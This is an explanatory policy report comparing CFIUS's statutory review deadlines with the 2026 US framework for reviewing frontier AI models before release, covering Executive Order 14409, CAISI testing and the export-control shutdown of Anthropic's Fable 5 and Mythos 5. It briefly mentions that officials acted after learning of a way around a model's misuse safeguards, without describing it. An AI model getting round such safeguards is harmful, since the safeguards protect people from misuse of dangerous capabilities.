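# CFIUS review timelines as a precedent for reviewing AI models before release

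## What CFIUS is and how it came to review foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, chaired by the Secretary of the Treasury, that examines foreign investment in American companies and land for risks to national security. CFIUS can clear a deal, clear it on conditions, or send it to the President, who alone can prohibit it. These powers and their deadlines come from Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. CFIUS reviewed 347 filings in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). Presidents have prohibited only 11 deals since 1990, and the government ultimately did not enforce two of those orders.

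CFIUS does not review most foreign investment. The United States receives more of it than any other country, and American policy has long been to welcome it. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS says it reviews deals only for national security, so it does not consider their general merits for shareholders or consumers.

### Why a foreign buyer can be a security risk

Suppose a firm in Ohio makes infrared sensors. Most go into farm drones, but the best go to the Air Force, which has no other supplier. The factory is two miles from a military test range. A foreign company whose largest shareholder is the government of a rival state offers to buy the firm at a good price, and the owners want to sell.

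Once the sale closes, the new owner has access to the company's drawings, order book and building without having to steal anything. It can send the sensor designs to engineers abroad, delay or stop deliveries to the Air Force, and put its own people in an office with a view of the range.

CFIUS staff publish a one-page chart for companies, called a risk matrix, with eight categories of risk: technology transfer, supply assurance, proximity, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, information security, personal data and the integrity of products that the government relies on. A single deal can raise several of these risks.

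### From watching to blocking, 1975 to 2018

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order on May 7, 1975 (The White House, *Foreign Investment in the United States*, 1975). Oil-exporting countries were putting their new wealth into American stocks and bonds, and some people suspected political motives. The committee was meant partly to keep investment flowing. The order was issued to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions", according to a Treasury memorandum quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020).

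Ford's order gave six officials the job of monitoring foreign investment, reviewing cases with major implications for the national interest, and proposing new laws if they saw a need, but it gave them no power to stop an investment. The committee met only ten times between 1975 and 1980.

CFIUS became busier in the 1980s, mostly at the request of the Defense Department, which had its own leverage over buyers. When a Japanese firm tried to buy an American maker of specialty steel in 1983, the department classified the metals, which were used in military aircraft, and the buyer withdrew. Two years later another Japanese company bought a maker of military ball bearings after agreeing to keep production in the United States. In 1987 a French firm bought an American company's computer division after the division's classified contracts had moved to the American parent. The government was therefore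 negotiating conditions on foreign acquisitions before it had the power to block them.

That power came in 1988, after Japanese takeovers had alarmed Congress. Until then, to stop a purchase, the President had to declare a national emergency, or regulators had to find a breach of antitrust, environmental or securities law. The Exon-Florio amendment to the Defense Production Act let the President suspend or prohibit a foreign takeover that threatened to impair national security. Its scope was the subject of a long fight. An early draft also protected "essential commerce", which the Reagan administration opposed as a step toward general economic control. President Reagan vetoed the first version of the trade bill that carried the amendment, partly for that reason, and Congress dropped the phrase. Reagan then delegated the work of reviewing deals to CFIUS, which the 1988 statute did not mention.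 President George H. W. Bush first used the new power in 1990, when he ordered a Chinese state aerospace company to sell MAMCO, a Seattle maker of aircraft parts. The worry was that owning MAMCO would give the buyer access to things it would otherwise have needed an export license to obtain.

A deal that CFIUS had already approved led to the next reform. In 2006 Dubai Ports World, a company controlled by a foreign government, was buying a British firm that ran commercial operations at six American ports. A 1992 amendment required a full investigation when a foreign government controlled the buyer and the purchase could affect national security. Many members of Congress thought this required an investigation of every such buyer. CFIUS had concluded in its first, shorter review that the purchase could not affect national security, so it had not investigated further. Members introduced more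 than 25 bills on foreign investment, and Dubai Ports World sold the American operations to a unit of the insurer AIG.

Congress then passed the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007, which put the committee itself into statute, required the Treasury to name a lead agency for each case, and made senior officials certify to Congress that a cleared deal left no unresolved security concern. The public record does not establish whether CFIUS's analysis of the ports deal was sound. But Congress had lost confidence in the short, confidential process, and much of the act deals with reporting to Congress.

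The fourth step was the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA). By then the concern was Chinese investment in American technology, including small stakes that gave an investor no control but did give it a board seat or access to unpublished technical work. FIRRMA let CFIUS review such stakes in American businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It also extended review to land deals near military bases and ports, changes in an existing investor's rights, and arrangements meant to evade review. The law made some filings mandatory, lengthened the first stage of review, and provided for filing fees, more staff and $20 million a year. Investors from a few close allies, such as Australia and Britain, may be exempt from some of the rules.

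Presidential prohibitions remain rare but have become more common, with nine of the 11 dating from 2016 or later. The more important change is in what the committee can do short of a prohibition. *CFIUS at 50* (2026), a review of the committee's record by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, describes a body that was essentially an observer in 1975 but by 2025 could find a deal that nobody had filed, compel a filing, impose conditions on how a company runs itself, and inspect it for years afterward. Congress and successive presidents built up these powers over more than four decades, usually in response to a particular deal or a wave of them.

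### Who sits on the committee

CFIUS has nine full voting members and lists their agencies on its website. Seven members head the departments of the Treasury, Defense, State, Justice, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security, and the Treasury chairs the committee. The other two are the head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the U.S. Trade Representative, both from the Executive Office of the President.

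The Secretary of Agriculture joins for deals that involve farmland, agricultural biotechnology or the food supply chain. Five White House offices, including the National Security Council, observe and sometimes take part. The Secretary of Labor is a non-voting member.

The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, is a nonvoting member of CFIUS with a large role in each case. The Director analyzes the threat a deal poses, drawing on the views of the relevant intelligence agencies, and must identify gaps in what they know. Section 721, codified in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, bars the Director from any policy role on the committee beyond that analysis and requires CFIUS to preserve the Director's independence. This separates the people who estimate the danger from the people who decide what to do about it.

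### What companies file and what they get

A *covered transaction* is a deal that CFIUS has legal authority to review. The clearest example is a merger or purchase that could give a foreign person control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important company matters, whether or not the investor uses it, so an investor can have control without owning most of the shares. The purchase of the Ohio sensor firm is clearly covered. If the foreign company instead bought 5 percent of the firm and took a board seat, the deal could still be covered, provided the sensors count as critical technology. A 5 percent stake with no board seat, no access to technical secrets and no say in decisions would generally not be covered.

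The parties to a covered transaction can report it to CFIUS in a *notice* or a *declaration*. A notice is the full filing. Treasury staff check that it is complete before passing it to the other agencies, and its acceptance starts a 45-day review. A declaration is a short form, generally no longer than five pages, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days. CFIUS may clear the deal based on the declaration, ask for a full notice, open a review on its own initiative, or reply that it doesn't have enough information to finish its work. In that last case, the parties may file a notice if they want a definite clearance.

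Filing is voluntary for most deals. Companies file anyway, and accept the delay, because a cleared deal receives a *safe harbor*, which is protection from a second review. CFIUS can reopen a cleared deal only if a party gave it false information, left out something important, or seriously breaks the conditions of the clearance. If nobody files a covered transaction, CFIUS can review it years after it closes, and the President can order the buyer to sell.

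### The test: threat, vulnerability and consequence

Before CFIUS suspends a deal, imposes conditions or refers a case to the President, it must carry out a risk analysis with three parts, which it defines on its website. *Threat* is whether the foreign buyer has the intent and capability to harm American national security. *Vulnerability* covers the ways the American business, by its nature, leaves national security open to harm. *Consequence* is the damage that could reasonably follow if the buyer exploited that vulnerability.

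In the Ohio case all three are high, because the buyer answers to a rival government, the firm holds military designs, and the Air Force has no other supplier. Changing one fact would change the analysis. A pension fund from an allied country might present almost no threat, even though the factory and its secrets are the same. If the firm made only garden lamps and stood far from any base, a hostile buyer would find little to exploit. If four other companies made equally good sensors, a halt in deliveries would be an inconvenience, though the loss of the designs would still matter. The method gives no formula for combining the three, so the agencies have to use their judgment.

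The President and the committee have broad discretion to decide what bears on national security. Section 721 does not define the term, except to include homeland security and critical infrastructure. It lists factors to consider, such as the needs of defense production and American technological leadership, and allows any other factor that the President or the committee finds appropriate. President Biden used this discretion in a 2022 order to direct attention to supply chains, cybersecurity, sensitive data and the combined effect of many investments in one industry.

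Two requirements limit this discretion. First, there must be credible evidence of the risk. For the President to prohibit a deal, that evidence must support a belief that the foreign buyer "might take action" that threatens to impair national security. "Might" is a low standard that allows the government to act before any harm occurs, but the evidence must still concern a particular buyer. Second, other laws must be inadequate to protect national security. If export controls alone would keep the sensor designs in the country, CFIUS should leave that risk to them. This comparison excludes the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which a president can restrict foreign dealings after declaring an emergency. Any conditions placed on a deal must also be likely to work, and the government must be able to verify and enforce them.

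### Why CFIUS interests people who design AI reviews

A *release hold* is a period in which a developer may not release an AI model, or agrees not to, while the government examines it. A CFIUS review already has many of the same features. A private company is ready to act and loses money by waiting. Several agencies examine how the company's plan would affect national security, under statutory deadlines and partly on secret evidence, and the President makes the final decision. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging the security risks of advanced models, and wants Congress to create a review agency. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, provides for a government review before release, but Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still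 not published the framework for it in October.

CFIUS has no power over AI releases as such, so the comparison is an analogy. Section 721 applies when a foreign person acquires an interest in an American business or in land, and an American developer that offers its own model to the public is selling no such interest. If a foreign fund bought a large stake in the developer, CFIUS could review that purchase and might impose conditions to protect the technology. The three-part test of threat, vulnerability and consequence also carries over only in part. Vulnerability and consequence have fair counterparts in what a model can do and how much damage its misuse could cause. Threat is harder to assess because the intelligence agencies in an investment case study a single named buyer, its owners and its history, while a public release may reach millions of users, most of them harmless and nearly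 all of them unknown to the government when it has to decide.

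## How the US government reviews AI models before release

Congress has not passed a law that sets up a review of AI models before release. The government relies instead on voluntary testing agreements, an executive order signed in June 2026, and a framework that officials wrote under that order but had not published by mid-October. In June, the government also used export control law against two models already on the market. These measures concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day.

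### CAISI's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Developers that sign an agreement with CAISI let it examine new models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic have had such agreements since 2024. CAISI added Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and a spokesperson said the two older agreements continued in renegotiated form. The expansion was a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation ahead of safeguards.

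CAISI's mandate is to test and advise. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists tasks including unclassified evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, guidance for industry, and studies of foreign models that might contain back doors. The center is also supposed to oppose foreign regulation that would burden American companies, and to serve as the industry's main contact in government. None of these tasks gives it the power to delay or stop a release. If CAISI finds that a model can help someone make a chemical weapon, it can tell the developer and other agencies, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

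The center runs some of its tests after release. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after Z.ai, a Chinese company, released it on June 16, 2026 as an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An American agency has little other choice when a foreign developer has no obligation to give it early access.

The public now sees less of this work. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Commerce Department announced that President Trump ordered the executive branch on September 29 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

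### The dropped draft and its 90 days

The push for a more formal review began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Mythos. Coleman (2026) writes in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, some of them decades old. Such a model is equally useful to a company repairing its software and to someone trying to break in.

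By May the White House had a draft executive order. According to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site relaying Axios' reporting, the draft included several layers of government review to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. Labs would share those models with the government at least 90 days before public release, and would also give certain critical infrastructure providers access. A White House official called talk of such orders speculation. President Trump then dropped the draft, and the order he signed on June 2 set a 30-day period, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*.

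Accounts differ on whether the draft was mandatory, but the available evidence, which is secondhand, points to a voluntary scheme. The Machine Herald's summary calls the framework voluntary but says in the same sentence that it would "require" labs to share their models. Most likely, a lab could decline to take part, but one that joined would have to give the government its 90 days.

The draft order's 90 days and the signed order's 30 days are different kinds of limit, so the President did not simply cut the review by two-thirds. The draft set a minimum period ending at public release, while the signed order sets a maximum period ending when the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which would normally happen before public release. A developer could comply with both texts by giving the model to the government 30 days before its partners and to its partners 60 days before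 the public.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

The order appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it is about defending computer networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a policy that presents AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Section 2 gave agencies 30 days for most of its tasks, which include hardening military and civilian systems. It also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. Another clause called for helping users such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

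These defensive aims explain much of Section 3, which deals with releases. If a new model can find flaws in a water plant's control software, the plant's operator would like to use the model before attackers can.

Section 3 gave three departments 60 days, until August 1, to build a review: the Treasury, Defense (which the order calls the Department of War) and Homeland Security. Defense was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. All three departments are also voting members of CFIUS. The Commerce Department, which already had CAISI and its testing agreements, received only a consulting role.

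Section 3(a) of the order requires the departments to maintain a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The clause does not mention biology or chemistry, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens could fall below the threshold. CAISI might still test such a model under a voluntary agreement.

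The Director of the NSA makes the decision and must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology assistant, the Director of CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Defense Department. What the Director decides is somewhat unclear, because the words "such a determination" follow a sentence about setting the threshold and could refer to the threshold, the designation of a particular model, or both. In practice, whoever controls a secret threshold largely controls the designations. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advised clients that a classified record and an undefined standard leave little room to challenge a designation.

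Section 3(b) sets out the framework. It describes three things that developers "would be able to" do, which makes each of them optional. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners, with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

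Suppose a developer wants to release a new model to a group of banks and power companies on October 1, and to everyone else on November 1. It could give the government access on September 1, and the 30 days would end before the partners got the model. The order has no rule for October, when the partners would have the model but the public would not. A short partner stage would give the banks little time to repair anything, while a long one would give them a powerful tool that their competitors could not buy.

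The choice of partners therefore matters commercially, and perhaps politically. It is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria for it and provides no appeal. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from a liberal policy group that is strongly critical of the administration, describes a hypothetical case in which officials accept one political party's national committee as a partner before an election and leave out the other's. That would be hard to reconcile with the order's stated purpose, but outsiders might not find out.

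Under Section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore cannot use Section 3 to impose such a requirement, but agencies keep any powers they have under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also denies private parties any enforceable right under the order, so a developer whose review ran to 45 days could not use the order to sue for its model's release.

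### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, a week after the President signed the order. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, explained that Fable 5 was the public version of a more restricted model, Mythos 5, and had stronger safeguards against misuse.

Three days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models. Export controls limit the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners, including those inside the United States. Commerce told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. The company could not check its users' nationality at that scale, so it disabled the models for everyone, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts in its summary of an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. The government reportedly acted after learning of a way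 around the model's safeguards.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, with conditions. The models went back on the market after further security work, according to *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

The episode shows how much harder it is to restrict only foreigners when the product is an online service. CFIUS deals with a named buyer and can ask who owns it. Commerce's order was aimed only at foreign users, but there was no way to separate them from American customers, who lost the models too. The order was not a release hold, because Fable 5 was already in public use, and it did not come from the new review, which the agencies had not yet built.

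Rozenshtein complains, according to the Small Wars Journal summary, that officials hold sweeping power over the most advanced models but have no consistent rules for when to use it. The Center for American Progress calls the June action a stark contradiction of the order's promise not to license models. That is doubtful as a reading of the text, since the promise covers only Section 3 and Commerce used a different law. The objection is stronger in practice, because a developer that reads "voluntary" in the order also knows that Commerce closed down two models ten days after the President signed it. The Center also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

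### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing a new model, GPT-5.6, while Anthropic's models were offline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 24. The next day, Axios reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Altman told employees in a memo that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model".

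On June 26, OpenAI released a preview to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch and was working with officials to reach general availability as fast as it could. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead. The broad release followed on July 9.

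This looks much like the trusted-partner stage in Section 3(b), and it came more than three weeks before the framework was due. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, noted in July that the procedures, standards and definitions were all still unpublished. So no public rule specified what officials were checking in GPT-5.6 or what result would satisfy them.

It is debatable whether OpenAI had a real choice. The company says it acted at the government's request, and no public order compelled it. The Center for American Progress regards the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and OpenAI's limited launch, two weeks after the export controls, is consistent with that view. But an Axios source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models, so fear of the same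 treatment cannot explain why the cooperation began. It could still explain why OpenAI gave up its open launch, but the public record does not show whether it did.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

On Monday, August 3, the White House said it had completed the framework by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when it would start, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff went through the document with AI companies the next day. The administration planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). This did not violate the order, which requires a classified benchmark but does not require publication of the framework.

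Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed at those meetings, who spoke anonymously to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework*. They said a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. A closed-source model is one that the developer keeps on its own systems and sells access to. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, so companies with less advanced systems can't be sure they fall outside it, though they probably will.

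The framework's definition seems broader than the order's benchmark in one respect, because a national security risk need not involve hacking. It is narrower in another, because the framework excludes open models, while the order refers to AI models in general. According to the same sources, the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

Excluding open-weight models is hard to defend on security grounds alone. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within days because the model ran on systems that the company controlled. Nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so only a review before release could keep it from people who would misuse it. The practical argument for the exclusion is that foreign developers such as Z.ai release powerful open models and have no reason to join an American scheme, so attackers would still have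 plenty of models to download if American ones were held back. The exclusion may not be final, since officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

The sources also said the government would keep a model in a high-security environment during its 30 days, limit which employees could use it, and keep detailed logs of who did. Theft is a serious worry because a copy of an unreleased frontier model would be valuable to a rival company or a foreign intelligence service. Officials from across the administration would take part in the review, and no single office would run it.

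Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible. Late training and added safeguards can change what a model will do, so it makes sense to test a near-final version. But the review then happens when a delay would hurt the developer most, after it has finished its work and perhaps planned the launch. If the review found a serious problem, the company would have to either delay the release or argue with the government.

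The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating developer may still share a model with foreign governments. If the framework barred such sharing, allied governments that test models themselves might not get access to a new American model until its public release.

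### Who carries out the reviews

The order spread responsibility across many offices, and by the fall the administration was reportedly planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by the news site The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center about six months earlier, which would place the invitation in the spring, before the President signed the order.

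In November the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The headline referred to concerns about the center's independence. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

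An informal reporting line weakens the kind of separation between analysis and policy that Section 721 protects in CFIUS cases, though it does not prove that anyone has altered a test result. A closer link could also help developers, who might get one answer instead of several if testers, cyber officials and the President's advisers all work from the same office.

CISA's role is less certain. The order made it one of the agencies that build the framework and one of those that the NSA must consult, and those duties remain in force. But CISA was not part of a separate White House AI task force that began work in the fall, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

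### The missing timing rules

Executive Order 14409 set firm deadlines for creating the review process but none for deciding individual cases. The periods that officials proposed, adopted or imposed in 2026 also had different starting points, endpoints and legal bases.

| Period | Length | Start | End | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft order, May | At least 90 days | Developer shares the model | Public release | Apparently voluntary; never signed |
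| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | Government gets access | Planned release to trusted partners | Voluntary |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | Export controls, June 12 | Controls lifted, June 30 | Export control law |
| GPT-5.6 | 13 days | Limited preview, June 26 | Broad release, July 9 | Government request |

Both of the actual restrictions lasted less than three weeks, which is short for a government review, but neither had a public end date. Anthropic and OpenAI each had to wait for officials to agree, and neither could have told customers on the first day how long that would take.

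The order does not specify when the 30 days begin. It describes a period of access before a planned release, so the count presumably starts when the government can first use the model. But a developer may first need the NSA to determine whether its model is a covered frontier model, and the NSA has no deadline for doing so. If that determination took three weeks and the access period then ran in full, the developer would wait 51 days before its first partner could use the model. Developers also often adjust a model until shortly before launch, and the order does not make clear whether a new version would need a new 30-day period.

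The phrase "up to 30 days" appears to set a cap, and the order contains no procedure for extending it, but the cap may have little effect because the scheme is voluntary. Officials who want more time can ask for it, as they asked OpenAI to limit its launch, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse. The unpublished framework may contain rules on extensions, but public accounts of it mention none.

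The order is least clear about what happens when the review period ends. Because it creates no licensing requirement, a developer may in principle release its model on day 31 even if the government has not finished its review, or on day 1 without taking part. But the order has no equivalent of the CFIUS safe harbor, which protects a cleared deal from a second review. A company could give the government the full 30 days, release its model, and still receive an export control letter the following week.

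## The statutory clock: review, investigation and presidential decision

Unlike Executive Order 14409, Section 721 sets a timetable for deciding each case. CFIUS has 45 days to review a deal and, if necessary, another 45 to investigate it. If CFIUS refers the case to the President, the President has 15 days to decide it, for a total of 105 days. In extraordinary circumstances, CFIUS can extend the investigation once by 15 days, which brings the total to 120.

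| Stage | Length | Begins | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 45 days | Treasury accepts the notice | Clearance or an investigation |
| Investigation | 45 days | No later than the end of the review | Clearance or referral to the President |
| Extension | 15 days, once | Day 45 of the investigation | Clearance or referral to the President |
| Presidential decision | 15 days | CFIUS finishes its investigation, or refers the case earlier | A public announcement |

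These are calendar days. If a review or investigation would end on a weekend or holiday, it runs to the next business day.

### Starting the clock

If the foreign buyer and the owners of the Ohio sensor firm file a notice, the 45-day review begins when Treasury staff accept it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for notices*, the staff first check that the notice is complete, confirm that the parties have paid the fee, and send copies to every committee member. They accept the notice on the next business day.

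Treasury has some control over the starting date because staff can reject an incomplete notice, or put off accepting it until the parties supply what is missing. Staff must accept the notice or send comments within ten business days only if the parties concede in it that CFIUS has authority over the deal. CFIUS took an average of 3.44 business days to accept a formal notice in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

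Treasury can also reject a notice after the clock has started, and the days already elapsed then no longer count. It may do so if the deal changes materially or if the parties are late in answering one of the committee's questions, for which they have three business days unless Treasury gives them longer. In an example from the regulations, a buyer first says it will not acquire a division that does classified work, then announces on day 40 of the review that it will. Treasury may then reject the notice. CFIUS rejected three notices in 2025. If it could not reject them, parties could file a thin or misleading notice and let the deadline approach while the agencies studied the wrong deal.

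### The first 45 days

Section 721 gives the Director of National Intelligence 30 days after CFIUS accepts a notice to deliver a threat analysis. The Director may start before acceptance and may add to the analysis later. But if the analysis arrives on day 30, the other agencies have only 15 days to compare it with their own work and decide whether they have concerns about the deal.

At the end of the review, CFIUS either clears the deal or opens an investigation. The statute calls for an investigation if the review finds that the deal threatens to impair national security and nothing has yet reduced the risk. Under the regulations, any one of the nine voting members can require an investigation by telling Treasury that it believes the threat exists and remains unresolved. CFIUS also investigates when the lead agency for the case recommends it and the committee agrees.

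By default, CFIUS investigates deals that would give a foreign government control of an American business. It also investigates deals that would give any foreign person control of critical infrastructure, if it finds that the deal could impair national security and the parties have not removed the risk. In either case, CFIUS can skip the investigation only if the heads or deputy heads of the Treasury and the lead agency jointly determine that the deal will not impair national security.

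If the rival state's shareholding gives it control of the Ohio buyer, CFIUS will investigate the purchase unless two very senior officials take responsibility for the decision not to. Under the current statute, CFIUS could still clear a purchase like the one Dubai Ports World made in the first stage, but Congress would know which officials had made that decision.

CFIUS investigated 114 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, or 55 percent. A company that files a notice should therefore plan for both a review and an investigation, even if it thinks its deal is harmless.

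### The investigation and its one extension

CFIUS's annual report describes an investigation as additional time to complete its assessment. The same agencies keep working on the same deal, with no pause between review and investigation. When the investigation period ends, CFIUS must either clear the deal or refer it to the President, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026*, a guide for investors.

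To request the 15-day extension, the head or deputy head of the lead agency must sign a written request that describes the extraordinary circumstances in detail. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of the Treasury then decides whether to grant it. The regulations define extraordinary circumstances as an event beyond anyone's control (*force majeure*) or a need to protect national security. The national security ground is broad enough to fit almost any investigation, but CFIUS extended only eight cases in 2025, about 7 percent of those it investigated. Requiring two senior signatures probably discourages requests. Parties who need more time can also withdraw the notice and refile it, which starts a new review.

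### The President's 15 days

CFIUS sends a case to the President if it recommends suspending or prohibiting the deal, if its members cannot agree on a recommendation, or if it wants the President to decide for some other reason. When the members disagree, the Treasury Secretary's report sets out their differing views. CFIUS may refer a case at any point in the review or investigation.

The President has 15 days to decide, counted from the end of the investigation or from an earlier referral. That would be too short to analyze a complicated company from scratch, but the President receives an analysis that the agencies may have spent three months preparing. The decision must be public, although most of the process before it is confidential. Only two of the notices filed in 2025 led to presidential decisions, and in both cases the President prohibited the purchase and ordered the buyer to sell.

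### If a deadline passes

The statute sets deadlines for CFIUS and the President, but its timing provisions do not treat silence as approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Finality of actions under section 721* preserves the President's power over a deal, including the power to order a sale, until CFIUS tells the parties in writing that the deal is outside its authority or that it has concluded all action, or until the President announces a decision not to act. If the investigation deadline passed without a letter, the Ohio buyer could complain that CFIUS had broken the law, but it would have no safe harbor.

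The statute does not say that the President loses the power to prohibit a deal by missing the 15-day deadline, and the regulation suggests that the President keeps it. A buyer could still argue that the power lapses, because the statute says the President "shall announce" a decision within that time. But a lawsuit would be slow and uncertain, and even a court order to decide would not clear the deal. Section 721 shields the President's actions and findings from judicial review and sends other challenges to a single federal appeals court.

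The pressure to meet the deadlines is therefore mostly political. CFIUS must certify the outcome of cleared cases to congressional leaders and committees. It must also report every year on how long its work took, so it would have to publish evidence of any regular delays.

### Who has to wait

Under this timetable, a party that files voluntarily could close its deal on day 10 of the review, because Section 721 has no general waiting period. Parties to a deal with a mandatory filing must file at least 30 days before closing. By contrast, under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, an American antitrust law, companies planning a sufficiently large merger must notify the government and then wait before closing, usually 30 days for a preliminary review (Applied Antitrust, 2025).

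During the government shutdown of October 2025, HSF Kramer's *Current funding lapse injects timing uncertainty to acquisitions/investments subject to CFIUS jurisdiction* (2025) advised parties to notify the Treasury before closing a deal that CFIUS had not yet approved. The firm warned that CFIUS's response would be uncertain, but it did not describe closing early as unlawful.

If a deal may pose a risk to national security, CFIUS can suspend it before it closes, for as long as the review or investigation lasts. If the deal has already closed, CFIUS can impose interim conditions that last until it finishes its work or the President acts. If the Ohio buyer had already taken over the factory, CFIUS could order it to stay away from the sensor designs in the meantime. The Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) requires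 the three-part risk analysis for either step, so CFIUS cannot routinely suspend every deal.

CFIUS rarely uses these powers. It imposed interim measures on two of the notices filed in 2025 and negotiated them for a third while it assessed changes to the deal. The power to suspend also seems to have a small gap, because the text ties a suspension to the review and investigation and does not mention the President's 15 days to decide. The President can suspend a deal directly, though, so the gap matters only if the President does nothing while the parties rush to close.

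The parties' own contract is usually what keeps a deal on hold. A purchase agreement can make CFIUS clearance a closing condition, so that the buyer doesn't have to pay and the seller doesn't have to hand over the company until CFIUS clears the deal. The parties can waive the condition, but HSF Kramer notes that a waiver usually requires the consent of the side the condition protects. A buyer has good reason to refuse, because without a safe harbor it might have to resell the company at a loss.

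Many of these contracts also set a long-stop date, after which a party may withdraw if the deal has not closed. The contracts bar closing until CFIUS issues its clearance, but the long-stop date does not move unless the parties agree to change it. A late decision can therefore end a deal that the government had no objection to.

### How long cases took in 2025

The annual report gives the time from acceptance to the end of a case, so the figures for investigated cases include the initial review.

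| Stage in which the case closed | Average | Median | Normal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 45.4 days | 45 days | 45 days |
| Investigation | 82.8 days | 91 days | 90 days |

CFIUS also says that it cleared 67 percent of covered transactions in the first stage, counting both declarations and notices. The share is only 52 percent when counted by filing, since CFIUS cleared 92 declarations and about 90 notices closed in review, out of 347 filings in 2025. The higher figure most likely counts each deal once, even if the parties filed a declaration and then a notice, or filed the same notice twice. A deal has roughly a two-in-three chance of clearing in the first stage, but a notice has a less than even chance.

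The averages show that CFIUS keeps closely to its deadlines and suggest that almost no review finishes early. If CFIUS accepted notices evenly through the working week and used every available day, the extra days from deadlines that fall on weekends would bring the average review to about 45.6 days. The actual average was 45.4. Declarations show the same pattern, with a median of exactly 30 days.

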